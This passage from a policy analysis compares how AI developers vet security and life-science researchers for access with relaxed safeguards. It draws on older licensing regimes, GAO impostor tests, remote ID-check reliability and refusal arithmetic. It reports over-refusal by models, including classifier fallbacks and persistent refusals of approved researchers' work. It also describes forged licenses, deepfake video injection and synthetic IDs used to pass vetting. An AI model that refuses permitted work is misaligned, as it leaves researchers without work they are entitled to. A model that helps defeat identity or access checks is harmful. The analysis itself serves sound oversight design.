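Seat limits reduce the number of accounts a thief could steal, but they don't limit how much work an approved person does with the model, and one person can run many AI agents at once. Defense Access has no default seat limit. On Anthropic's Team plans, Defense Access applies to every user in the organization, so accountants get the same relaxed safeguards as security staff.

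These customer conditions don't automatically cover a developer's own contractors, who may handle a model without applying to the program. The developer has to impose similar rules on them separately.

### Why work for clients needs another approval

Many security researchers work for clients, and Anthropic treats client work as a separate use. The basic approval covers an organization's own code, products and infrastructure, as well as independent bug bounty work within the bounty program's rules. A company that wants to serve customers must get another approval for each service or product.

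In a *managed service*, a company's staff use Claude on a customer's systems and deliver a finished result, such as a list of flaws or repaired code. The customer never writes a prompt or sees the model's raw output. Anthropic accepts applications for these services and aims to decide in about a week. The applicant must explain how the service runs and who operates the model, and a named company officer must sign off.

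A *constrained product* lets customers start the work themselves. For example, a software company might sell a scanner that examines a customer's code overnight. The customer can run the scanner but can't direct the model or see its raw output. When the three tiers began, Anthropic accepted no products. It now accepts constrained products for Defense Access, as long as it can retain the data.

Anthropic doesn't yet accept products that customers can prompt. Its rules don't include a reason, but the risk is fairly clear. If a vetted firm built a chat assistant on a model with relaxed safeguards, the firm's customers, whom Anthropic hasn't checked, could ask it for an exploit. Anthropic could ask for customer lists, as BIS did with data centers, but it would then depend on every firm to vet its customers properly.

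A constrained product reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. A customer could run the scanner on someone else's code to find its weaknesses. But the customer can't tell the model to write an attack, and the company that built the scanner decides what the results show.

Customers of some coding tools that run on Claude can use an enrollment link to apply directly to Anthropic for Defense or Red Team Access, if the tool's maker supports the program. Anthropic then vets the person who writes the prompts, so it doesn't have to rely on the toolmaker's judgment. This could eventually suit other products that let customers write prompts, although each customer would have to apply.

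### What OpenAI's members agree to

Organizations that apply for Trusted Access for Cyber accept a contract containing many of OpenAI's conditions. The terms described here date from early August 2026, just before OpenAI introduced Blue and Red. In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* still directed applicants to the same form, though OpenAI may have changed the terms since.

Under the August terms, OpenAI allows only legitimate, defensive and authorized security work by the customer's own staff. It approves specific credentials: the organization's identification number, its API keys and individual user accounts. Only employees who need access may have it. The customer may not share these credentials outside the organization, and may not share or sell the model's capabilities without OpenAI's written consent.

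The customer must also keep its application up to date, much as a validated end-user does. If a testing firm changes how it uses the model, it must tell OpenAI in writing. Failing to report a change or giving false information in the application is a material breach of the contract. A customer that suspects someone else is using its credentials must report this immediately.

OpenAI adds a financial penalty that the older programs in this comparison mostly lack. The customer must *indemnify* OpenAI, meaning the customer pays if a third party wins damages from OpenAI because someone used the credentials in breach of the terms. The liability limits in OpenAI's ordinary contract don't apply. Since the customer is responsible for all activity under its credentials, it could also have to pay for attacks by someone who stole them.

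The indemnity gives members a strong reason to protect their accounts, which drug wholesalers lacked when they filled suspicious orders. But an indemnity works only if the victim can trace the attack to the member's account and the member can pay. A large bank could probably pay, while a testing firm with six employees might go bankrupt. Such a firm may also decide that unlimited liability makes the program too risky to join. (Government bodies are exempt where the law forbids them to accept such terms.)

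A separate, narrower version for governments covers defensive work for an approved government mission, a government's own systems, or infrastructure that a government has identified as needing protection. Members may not use it for offensive operations, even official ones. Contractors can take part only for the approved government work, so a company that protects a ministry's network under this version would need another approval to protect its own network.

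### What members have found, and what they still can't do

Glasswing has produced the clearest result so far. By June, about two months after the program began, its first partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical software flaws. Anthropic said that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become slower than finding them, so the total doesn't measure how many systems became safer. Attackers would also have reason to steal records of flaws that companies haven't yet repaired.

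OpenAI says its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser and to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that 588 of those 948 flaws were previously unknown. In a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol, researchers had developed less than a fifth as many Linux exploits. According to Johnson, OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's owners, who repaired them.

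These findings show what the model can do when OpenAI's staff use it, but they provide little evidence about whether the vetting works. To judge the vetting, OpenAI would need to know how often approved members misuse their access and how many useful discoveries it would lose if it approved fewer people.

Members and would-be members have complained mostly about refusals. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) described high refusal rates for defenders across the leading models. Approval did not always end the refusals. OpenAI acknowledged that security researchers met persistent refusals even with GPT-5.5-Cyber, its most permissive model at the time, which completed only 57.3 percent of the requests in its test of advanced work. Anthropic warns approved members that its safeguards may still block work their tier allows.

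The rise to 95.0 percent with GPT-5.6-Cyber addresses that complaint, but the test measures only how many requests a model completes, so a model that never refused anything would score 100 percent. A fuller test would also check whether the model refuses requests that OpenAI wants to keep blocking for Red members.

In the fall, OpenAI told some members that it would use data from Daybreak Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. Security researchers feared that they would be training a competitor. Fouad Matin, who leads safety work at OpenAI, later said that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse.

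Cost can also keep defenders out, just as certification costs keep small traders out of AEO programs. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support for organizations that protect essential services, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits, mainly for work on open-source software.

Subsidies don't help a firm that is still waiting for approval. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that security companies now compete on access to models as well as on talent and data. If two firms bid for the same penetration test and only one has Red Team Access, the other can lose the contract because its review was delayed.

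## How do AI developers vet life-science researchers?

Biologists generally have to apply to OpenAI or Anthropic as part of an organization or research team, whereas freelance security researchers can apply to either developer's security program as individuals. Both developers rely heavily on the biologists' organization to supervise the people who use the model.

### What ordinary users can't ask

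Anthropic's biology safeguards used to be narrow. In 2025, co-founder Jared Kaplan told *Time* ("New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic") that the company was trying to block only "the most pernicious" misuses. It accepted that it might not stop every weapon that could kill people but not cause a pandemic.

A year later, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks. In the company's tests, the model could also have given a weapon maker significant help unavailable elsewhere. Medical research can resemble weapons work, as when scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxins in snake venom. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release for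 everyone by weeks or months.

The filter is a classifier that Anthropic trains on a written set of rules. At launch, Anthropic made it broad enough to catch many almost certainly harmless questions. Over the summer, Anthropic rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. This August change cut biology *fallbacks* (switches to a weaker model) by about 85 percent.

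Professional researchers gained much less than one might expect from that number. *Made with Fable 5.1*, which Anthropic published in September, describes the cut as applying to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If 100 biology questions used to cause fallbacks every minute, 85 from patients and students and 15 from laboratories, the change could have let through all 85 without helping a single laboratory.

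The real split isn't public, but figures for Anthropic's different products give some indication of it. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), by IntuitionLabs, a consultancy for drug companies, reports that fallbacks for any reason fell by about 67 percent on Claude.ai, the chat service, but by only 7 percent on the Claude Platform, which companies use to build their own software. Chat users probably ask more everyday health questions, although platform users may also trigger more of the cyber safeguards, which the August update didn't change.

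Anthropic still doesn't recommend its Fable models, including the current Fable 5.2, for professional biology research or drug development. Its safeguards still send a large fraction of dual-use biology questions to an Opus model.

### What a fallback costs a laboratory

When Fable switches models in a chat, the user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. Users can choose to have the conversation pause instead of switching models. IntuitionLabs points out that the classifier also scans connected files, search results and the model's memory, so a file the user connected earlier can cause a fallback even when the question is harmless. A laboratory that keeps its notes on toxins in a connected folder will presumably run into this often.

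Fallbacks also make results harder to reproduce. A team that runs the same analysis a thousand times may get some answers from Fable and the rest from Opus. The Claude Platform returns a refusal as a successful response with a special marker, so software that checks only for errors could treat it as a result. IntuitionLabs advises researchers to record which model produced each answer and to repeat any analysis that matters.

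A laboratory can lose considerable capability. Many medicines work by attaching to a target in the body, and a protein designed to do this is called a *binder*. Anthropic used Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards, to design binders for 12 targets. Two outside organizations tested the designs, and nearly half worked, compared with a typical rate of 10 to 15 percent. But Fable passes requests on some subjects, including molecular design, to Opus, so an ordinary subscriber can't use Fable for this work.

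The safeguards may account for more of this loss than the choice of model does. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 percent on a test of binder design, while Opus 5.5 scored 82.6 percent with its safeguards off. A laboratory with unrestricted access to Opus 5.5 would therefore get nearly as much help with this task as it would from Mythos. A cautious developer could help some researchers this way without giving them its best model, but it should vet them almost as carefully as it would vet Mythos users, since the two models perform similarly on this task.

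Such broad blocking does stop dangerous requests. The safeguards refused 94.2 percent of the hazardous prompts in a test by the biosecurity organization SecureBio, according to IntuitionLabs, so about one in 17 got through. Refusals can also make AI progress look slower than it is. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* notes that some newer models score lower on biology tests than older ones from the same family because they refuse the risky tasks.

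### OpenAI's four routes

OpenAI has described four ways for life scientists to get fewer refusals or a more capable model. They overlap, and the newer ones may have largely replaced the first.

| Route | Who may apply | What OpenAI looks for | What approved users get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life Science Research Special Access Program | Selected institutions with a service agreement | Biosafety and security controls, and a suitable use | More detailed answers on dual-use topics |
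| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organizations whose mission fits the research | Misconduct reporting, insider-risk controls and a named lead | OpenAI's mainline models for biology work |
| GPT-Rosalind | Eligible institutions | Similar controls, strict account security and a clear public benefit | OpenAI's most capable life-science model |
| Rosalind Biodefense | Universities, nonprofits, smaller companies and other research teams | A credible defensive project and a plan for conducting it responsibly | Free use of GPT-Rosalind |

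OpenAI's special access program seems to be the oldest. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* refers to the safety report for ChatGPT agent, which was released in July 2025 and was the first model OpenAI treated as highly capable in biology. An institution must request an application from its OpenAI account representative, so only existing customers can apply. Even for approved institutions, OpenAI blocks answers associated with weaponization and monitors for abuse.

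Trusted Access for Biology Research covers the widest range of work. As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* allowed vaccine development, genomics, public-health work, regulatory compliance and supervised teaching, among other uses. The research has to fit the institution's mission, which would help OpenAI notice mismatches, such as a property company asking to study viruses.

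The applicant confirms that its institution has policies on misconduct and a way to report it, such as an anonymous channel. The institution must also have controls against insider risk, the danger that someone with legitimate access will misuse it. OpenAI's examples include regular reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and dividing sensitive duties between people. A named person must oversee use of the program and respond to insider threats. If the institution suspects misuse, unauthorized access or any breach of the terms, it must tell OpenAI within 24 hours.

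Suppose a technician notices a colleague asking the model about a virus unrelated to their project. She uses the reporting channel, the named lead removes the colleague's access, and OpenAI hears about it the next day. Without that channel, the 24-hour rule would not help, because nobody responsible would have suspected anything.

The institution may also be tempted to handle a minor case internally instead of reporting it, because OpenAI can suspend the institution's access without a refund and the terms include an indemnity like the one in OpenAI's security program. The DEA faced a similar problem when it relied on wholesalers to report their own customers.

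OpenAI accepts a ticked box as confirmation that these controls exist, though it can request documents before approval or at any time afterward. A university can tick the box whether or not it enforces its misconduct policy.

OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model built for biology and drug discovery, in April 2026, according to its *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* reports that the first customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, the Allen Institute and the equipment maker Thermo Fisher Scientific. OpenAI's *Request access* requires institutions to give access only to people with a defined and approved need, and to remove it promptly when that need ends. The person who submits the application must pass a government identity check, but the institution decides who else may use the model.

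OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* works more like a research grant. Applicants describe their team, what they will build or study, what success would look like, and their budget. They get 2,500 characters, roughly 400 words, to explain their security and access controls. OpenAI considers proposals from anywhere in the world and lets unsuccessful teams revise and resubmit, but it doesn't give them detailed feedback.

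The projects include early detection of outbreaks, disease modeling and medical countermeasures. OpenAI also extends GPT-Rosalind to selected US government and allied partners, according to *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. One early partner, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, plans to use GPT-Rosalind in a system that screens mutant enzymes for treatments and helps characterize new biological threats. CEPI, an international coalition that speeds up vaccine development, also has access.

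OpenAI gives priority to biodefense teams that plan to share their results widely. This is sensible for a model of how flu spreads through schools, but a team that publishes how well its screening tool detects dangerous DNA might also reveal what the tool misses. Reviewers should therefore find out what each team would keep private as well as what it would share.

### Anthropic's team and project grants

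Biologists had few options at Anthropic in the first months after Fable 5's release. In July, Anthropic (2026) invited proposals for research on rare diseases and said that funded projects might be eligible for exemptions from the biology classifiers. In August, it offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions. The head of an academic or nonprofit laboratory had to pass a check and could then add the other researchers. Passing the check did not lift the safeguards, and *Expanding support for scientists* stated that biologists and chemists would still be limited to Opus-class models.

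Anthropic introduced the Life Sciences Verification Program in September, after enrolling the first participants in partnership with the US government. Participation was initially by invitation. By November 9, organizations doing beneficial biomedical research could apply, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The program covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, and safeguards outside the life sciences stay in place. Approved life scientists can now use Mythos 5.2, the newest and most capable of these models. Anthropic doesn't distinguish between the program's two kinds of grant when describing that model.

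A *Standard Use* grant covers a team, which has to renew it every year. A *High-risk Use* grant covers a single project, lifts the life-science safeguards, and comes up for renewal every six months.

A vaccine laboratory with eight researchers might need only one Standard Use grant for most of its work, such as analyzing trial data. If two of the researchers want to study which mutations help a virus escape antibodies, they might need a High-risk Use grant for that project. That grant wouldn't cover the other six researchers' projects or the next virus the two decide to study.

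The shorter period limits how long a mistake can last. If a user starts misusing the model at a random point in the grant period and nobody notices before the next renewal, the misuse lasts an average of three months under a project grant and six under a team grant. But a laboratory with five high-risk projects would need ten renewals a year instead of one for the whole team, and reviewers who are short of time may start approving them without reading them closely.

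Six months is also shorter than the renewal periods in the older programs, which range from one to four years. Frequent reviews make more sense for AI because the approved item keeps changing. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, Mythos 5.1 on September 1 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, about one every 11 weeks. At that pace, a yearly grant would span four or five new models.

Anthropic says that security customers' approvals extend to future models. If life-science grants work the same way, a reviewer who approves a team is also approving it for models that nobody has tested yet. This is a concern because Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 more capable in biology than Mythos 5, although still below the next risk tier in its safety policy. Renewals let reviewers consider whether a team they trusted with an older model should have access to a newer one.

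Project grants also require a clear definition of what each project covers. DEA lets marijuana researchers change their plans as long as their drug supply stays the same, but an AI developer has no supply to measure. A researcher can move from one protein to a more dangerous one within a single conversation, and may have good scientific reasons for doing so. A narrow grant would interrupt honest researchers whenever they got unexpected results, but broadening it to avoid this would make it almost the same as a team grant.

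Drug companies may also worry about data retention, because they don't want outsiders to see molecules they haven't yet patented. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default. Until a new monitoring system is ready, it lets some security customers with existing zero data retention arrangements keep them for Mythos 5.2, so it doesn't store their prompts and outputs. It mentions no such exception for life scientists.

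### Approving institutions, people or projects

Approving an institution takes relatively little work, because one review can cover hundreds of users and the institution already knows who they are. But the developer has to trust the institution's judgment about everyone it admits, including people it hires after the review. Approving individuals establishes exactly who is using the model, and scientists could in principle keep their approval when they change jobs. However, the developer learns little about what they will do in the new job.

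In a project review, the reviewer examines the end-use directly and can compare the proposed research with what the team later does, which is hard when the approval is only for "biomedical research". Project reviews also take the most work, since the reviewer has to understand the science well enough to tell whether a team needs the dangerous part of the proposed research. This would be excessive for ordinary laboratory work, so Anthropic's division between team and project grants seems sensible.

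OpenAI says it wants to distinguish "credible, well-governed life-sciences users" from people with no scientific need for access. It asks individual security researchers for much less institutional evidence, and there are several good reasons for the difference.

Security researchers can do valuable work at home with a laptop, and many companies pay them individually through bug bounties. Biologists usually need laboratories, samples and permits, which belong to institutions. A rule that excluded people without an employer would therefore shut out many good security researchers but fewer biologists.

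A security tester can show an AI developer a contract in which a computer system's owner permits the attack, but nobody can give a life-science researcher permission on behalf of everyone who might catch a virus. An institution's biosafety review is probably the closest substitute, because people other than the researcher have considered the danger and can stop the work.

Biological mistakes may also be harder to undo. A company can repair a software flaw, often within days, but no one can recall a virus that has started to spread. Cyberattacks can also kill people, for example by shutting down a hospital, but a developer has reason to accept fewer errors when the worst outcome is a pandemic.

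Institutional oversight can still miss how researchers use AI, because a biosafety committee can inspect freezers and approve experiments without ever seeing what researchers ask a model. OpenAI requires a named person to oversee access, which addresses this gap if that person has the time and records to do it. A trusted scientist in a well-run laboratory can still misuse a model, so the developer also has to check what approved users do.

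The conditions suit large organizations best. A startup with three employees can hardly divide sensitive duties among different people, and colleagues there would soon work out who had made an anonymous complaint. A computational biologist who works from home with public data may not need a laboratory, so an institutional requirement would exclude her for lacking laboratory oversight that her work doesn't call for. OpenAI could instead ask such applicants to define a narrow project and name an outside supervisor.

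### What researchers complain about

Fable 5's launch in June drew a quick backlash from AI researchers. Anthropic was promoting Fable 5's abilities in drug discovery while its safeguards sent biology and chemistry questions to an earlier model, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Some users' sessions stopped mid-task. In August The Next Web quoted an observer who joked that the model still refused to answer basic biology questions.

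Anthropic said at launch that its safeguards wrongly interrupted fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. That average includes sessions with programmers and novelists who never mention biology, so it could be accurate even if a virologist was wrongly interrupted in almost every session.

Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests among AI models, said his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic had told Axios in June that it was starting conservatively and would improve the safeguards over time. It improved them for everyday questions within two months, but professional biologists without an invitation had to wait longer for a way to apply.

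IntuitionLabs noted in early September that Anthropic had published no detailed eligibility criteria for its life-science program. It suggested that developers keep such details private because information about AI and biological threats can itself be dangerous. That is a good reason to keep the classifier's exact rules secret, but a weak one for hiding what a laboratory must do to qualify. OpenAI publishes its requirements, which an honest laboratory could use to prepare, and an attacker learns nothing useful from the fact that applicants need a misconduct policy. Anthropic has since opened an application form, which may partly make up for the missing criteria.

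OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work. It defends the safeguards as a conservative approach to dual-use cases and offers trusted access as the remedy.

An international group of more than 100 scientists has called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data used to train AI systems, Axios reported. A model trained without this data would be safer if an impostor gained access, but less useful to approved researchers, and no access program could supply the missing knowledge.

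## What can checks before approval establish?

An applicant with a genuine passport may still plan to misuse a model, while an honest and skilled researcher may have none of the certificates a reviewer wants to see. An application for verified access mixes four questions, and evidence that answers one may be useless for the others:

- Is this person or firm real?
- Does the applicant control the account that will receive access?
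- Does the applicant do the work it claims to do?
- Will it use the access as promised?

### Which evidence answers which question

Suppose someone applies in the name of a penetration testing firm. A business register shows that the firm exists, and an identity document and live photo show who the applicant is. But anyone can copy a firm's name and registration number from a public register, so the developer still has to find out whether the applicant acts for the firm.

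Anthropic requires an owner or administrator of the organization's account to submit the application. Customers who use Claude through a cloud provider must also link their cloud account, usually by running a command that shows they administer it. This is strong evidence that the applicant controls the account, although someone with an administrator's stolen login could also pass.

| Evidence | What it helps establish | What it leaves open |
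|---|---|---|
| Identity document and live photo | The applicant is a real, named person | That person's job and plans |
| Business register entry | The firm exists in law | Whether it does any business, and whether the applicant acts for it |
| Linked cloud account | The applicant controls the account | Who the applicant is |
| Professional credential | An outside body has recognized the applicant's skill or work | Whether the applicant uses that skill honestly |
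| Client reference | The firm has done such work before | Whether the client is independent of the firm |
| Site visit | The firm has the premises, equipment and staff it described | What happens after the visitor leaves |

Checks before approval cannot establish whether an applicant will keep its promises after approval. Reviewers can make misuse less likely by looking at past conduct, as BIS does, or asking for a project plan. Requiring a real name also helps, because an applicant who has given one has more to lose by breaking the rules.

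An organization can also answer every question honestly and still employ someone dangerous. In April 2019, a technician stole three radiography devices from his workplace in Arizona. According to a court filing cited in GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), he intended to release the radioactive material at a nearby mall, but police arrested him first. Reviewing his employer's application probably would not have revealed this danger.

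### Invented companies with real licenses

An organization that screens customers can't easily count the impostors it has approved, because they look like its other customers. In three investigations, GAO used its own impostors to test US controls on radioactive materials and found some weaknesses. Hospitals and construction companies use these materials, but terrorists could put them in a *dirty bomb*, an explosive device that scatters them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses buyers in some states and lets the other states license their own.

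As Kutz, Aloise and Cooney describe in *Nuclear Security* (2007), GAO began with two companies that existed only on paper. One applied to the NRC and the other to a state regulator. After nine days, an NRC examiner called to explain what was wrong with the application and to ask for a written promise that the company would bring its machines back to its office before moving them to a new construction site. The company had no office, but the investigators faxed the promise anyway. The NRC sent them a license about four weeks after they applied.

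NRC guidance listed 12 screening checks meant to expose impostors, including an internet search for the company, but examiners could skip them if they saw no reason for suspicion. An impostor could therefore avoid the checks by filling in the form competently.

The state regulator told GAO's other company that an examiner would inspect its office and storage site before it could get a license, so GAO withdrew the application. The inspection was part of a seven-month process, according to PBS News Hour. Honest applicants in that state presumably waited much longer than the NRC's applicants did.

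The NRC suspended its licensing while it decided what to change. In 2008 it told examiners to stop presuming applicants were acting in good faith and to visit every applicant they didn't already know.

GAO tested the new rules in 2015 with three more invented companies and published the results in *Nuclear Security* (2016). It rented an empty unit for each but did nothing to make the units look like working businesses, so a careful visitor should have refused all three.

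Two regulators asked GAO's investigators for evidence before granting a license. One asked detailed questions about the company's experience, requested a business license that the investigators couldn't provide, and tried to verify the work history of the company's radiation safety officer, which GAO had made up. The other wanted to see proper storage and security in place first. The official who visited the third company accepted promises to build the facilities and hire the staff later, then handed over the license at the end of the visit.

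That official had not followed all of the state's own procedures, according to NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*. Yet the state had received satisfactory marks in every area of its latest NRC review, so a good general rating evidently didn't guarantee a careful visit. By contrast, one of the regulators that refused GAO had recently been under closer supervision because of problems with its licensing staff.

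GAO obtained two licenses in five attempts. Five attempts are too few to estimate a failure rate, and GAO didn't choose the states at random. But the only regulator that decided without a site visit approved an invented company. A site visit, or the prospect of one, stopped three of the other four applications.

After the second test, the state revoked the license and the NRC gave examiners more training. Since 2019, NRC guidance has required an in-person visit to every unknown applicant, with questions about security.

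### Forging the approval

In both tests, the investigators also altered the license they had received, and suppliers agreed to sell them more material than the regulator had allowed. For the test GAO published in 2022, they forged licenses, sent copies to two American sellers, and paid for the material. Both sellers shipped it, and GAO refused the packages on delivery. For the quantities involved, a seller could rely on a copy of the license without contacting the regulator. The investigators had not applied for a license, so the stricter site visits could not catch them.

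A more careful foreign seller contacted the state that had supposedly issued the license. The state recognized the forgery and alerted the FBI. US rules didn't require the seller to check, and checking could have lost it a sale.

The NRC considered making such checks compulsory, but the draft rule failed in March 2024 when the commissioners split two to two. The agency had earlier declined to issue an emergency rule because it might disrupt important medical, academic and industrial uses, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC and GAO seem to clash on urgency of “dirty bomb” danger*. In March 2026, GAO still listed both of its 2022 recommendations as open. The NRC expected to finish work on security features for its licenses in early 2027, almost 20 years after the first test.

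AI developers can largely avoid this problem with their own approvals because they attach them to accounts on their own systems. But they also rely on documents from other organizations, such as certificates, test reports and client references. Reviewers can look up a certificate in the issuer's directory, as the foreign seller did, but if they accept an uploaded copy they make the same mistake as the two American sellers. Even a genuine document may have been issued after very little checking, as DEA's pharmacy registrations often were.

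### How reliable are remote identity checks?

AI developers rarely meet their applicants, so they depend on software to examine a photographed identity document, compare its portrait with a selfie, and look for signs that the selfie shows a live person. The US Department of Homeland Security tested commercial products for each of these tasks in its Remote Identity Validation Rally.

Document checks had the worst results. Five of the seven products accepted more fraudulent documents than the department's minimum standard allowed, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. One product rejected only 0.6 percent of genuine documents but accepted 13.8 percent of fraudulent ones. Another rejected more than 97 percent of genuine documents and still accepted over 10 percent of fraudulent ones. Only one product met all the minimum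 standards.

Only four of 18 products that checked for a live person stopped enough fake faces to meet the standard. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that one of the four stopped every fake face but rejected about 6 percent of genuine users.

Products were better at comparing selfies with identity documents, and ten of 16 met all the minimum standards. But the median product's error rate rose 11-fold when impostors were demographically similar to the document's owner, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. A criminal with several stolen documents would presumably pick one whose owner resembles him.

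The department's results show that "we verify government ID" can describe either a fairly good check or a very poor one. They don't show how well any particular AI developer checks its applicants, because the department did not name the products.

An attacker can also feed synthetic video directly into the verification software instead of showing a fake face to a camera. Firc, Drtil and colleagues tested a defense against this in *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026). Their system prompted users to make random movements and checked the image for flaws. It accepted two of 72 attacks that used live face-swapping programs and rejected four of 36 genuine sessions. Some movements helped much more than others, and one kind made detection worse against one of the two programs. The study had only six volunteers and excluded sessions that timed out, so the error rates could be quite different in ordinary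 use.

Asking an employee to watch the video may not help much. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) showed volunteers manipulated clips and recorded their answers, eye movements and brain activity. None of these revealed the fakes, so the paper recommends automated detection and proof of where a video came from instead of relying on viewers.

There is more disagreement about synthetic documents. In *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra tested publicly available detection models on synthetic identity cards from a source the models had not seen before. Even the best models missed more than a quarter of the cards. Their survey also describes an underground website that charged about $15 for a fake document. Its operator sold more than 10,000 before his arrest.

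*Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (2026) gives less cause for concern. It found that open-source image models could copy a document's layout and colors but not the fine detail of its material and texture. These results are compatible because a forgery that would fail a close examination can still get past software that doesn't check those details.

Reading the chip in a modern passport is safer than checking a picture of the passport, because a forger can't copy the chip's cryptographic proof from a picture. However, Das and colleagues note that many remote checks can't use the chip. A criminal who applied with his own passport would pass even a perfect chip check.

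### Why most refused applicants are honest

Suppose 10,000 people apply for an access tier and 10 of them are malicious. The developer's checks refuse 90 percent of the malicious applicants and 5 percent of the honest ones. The checks therefore let in one malicious applicant and refuse the other nine, along with about 500 honest people, so fewer than 2 percent of the refused applicants are malicious.

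In general, if *p* is the share of applicants who are malicious, *s* is the share of those the checks stop, and *f* is the share of honest applicants they refuse, then the malicious share of refusals is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is tiny, most refused applicants are honest even if *f* is small, because honest applicants far outnumber malicious ones. A developer should therefore not treat a refusal as evidence of bad intent, or give other developers a list of refused applicants as a list of suspects.

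Suppose the same 10 malicious people apply for a high-risk tier with only 200 applicants. The table compares the ordinary checks with stricter ones that stop 99 percent of malicious applicants but refuse 20 percent of honest ones. The numbers are invented, and fractions are averages over many such groups.

| | Broad tier, ordinary checks | Broad tier, strict checks | Small tier, ordinary checks | Small tier, strict checks |
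|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 10,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Honest applicants refused | 500 | 1,998 | 9.5 | 38 |
| Malicious applicants approved | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Malicious share of refusals | 1.8% | 0.5% | 49% | 21% |
| Malicious share of approved users | 1 in 9,500 | 1 in 80,000 | 1 in 180 | 1 in 1,500 |

Ordinary checks give much weaker assurance in the small tier than in the broad tier because a larger share of the small tier's applicants are malicious. About one in 180 approved users in the small tier is malicious, compared with one in 9,500 in the broad tier. Reviewers might still feel that the system works well, because nearly half of the refusals in the small tier are correct.

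The table also shows where stricter checks are worthwhile. In the broad tier, they refuse about 1,500 more honest applicants and stop an average of 0.9 more malicious ones, or roughly 1,700 honest refusals for each additional malicious applicant stopped. In the small tier, the ratio is about 32 to one. If *H* is the harm from approving a malicious applicant and *C* is the harm from refusing an honest one, stricter checks are worthwhile only when *H* is more than about 1,700 times *C* in the broad tier, or about 32 times *C* in the small tier. *H* is also likely to be larger in the small tier because the access is more dangerous, although a refused specialist may lose more too.

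A developer doesn't know how many of its applicants are malicious or what share of them it stops. It could learn something about that share by testing its reviewers with invented applicants, a method GAO has used. A dozen tests wouldn't give a precise rate, but they might reveal a reviewer who never contacts references.

### Which checks should rise with the tier

Adding checks at every level would be a mistake because wrongful refusals add up. If an applicant must pass four independent checks and each wrongly refuses 5 percent of honest people, about 19 percent of honest applicants will fail at least one. The developer should therefore use a few checks that honest people can easily pass for a broad tier and save the demanding ones for smaller tiers.

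Every tier should require strong proof of account control. A stolen account is dangerous even when its owner has excellent credentials, and the check excludes few honest customers because an administrator can link an account in minutes.

Identity checks should become stricter in higher tiers, and standards already exist for this. The US standards agency NIST sets requirements for three levels of identity assurance in *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Choong and colleagues, 2025). *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) describes a European standard with a baseline and an extended level, which requires independent testing of defenses against injected video. A developer could accept a photographed document and selfie for defensive work, and require a check of the document's chip or an in-person check for its most dangerous tier.

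Requirements for evidence about the applicant's work should increase the most from tier to tier, because better identity checks can't distinguish a professional tester from a criminal with valid identification. In a basic tier, a description of the work may be enough. At the next tier, a reviewer can confirm credentials with the issuer and contact a client through a number the reviewer found independently. For the highest tier, the reviewer should also interview the people who will do the work.

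Some simple checks are worth making in every tier that admits organizations. In a 2008 test of a federal program for small businesses, GAO obtained certification for four invented firms, including one whose main office address was a Starbucks, which an internet search would have revealed. Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, also checks addresses. According to GAO, its contractors should normally order a site visit if its database flags a clinic's address as vacant, invalid or a commercial mail drop.

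Site visits are less informative for a security firm whose employees all work from home. But much of what exposed one of GAO's invented companies in 2015 could have been done remotely. The officials asked about past jobs, requested documents and tried to verify an employee's work history. A reviewer who understands security testing could do the same in an hour-long call, and should also contact former employers separately in case the person on the screen is an impostor. A visit would show more at a laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens, because the equipment and the people who supervise its use are there.

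Applicants promise to use access properly, and higher tiers can require a more specific plan for that use. If a firm writes that it will be "testing these three payment systems for this bank until March", the reviewer can ask the bank whether it agreed to the tests, though the plan still won't reveal a hidden purpose.

### Trying again after a week

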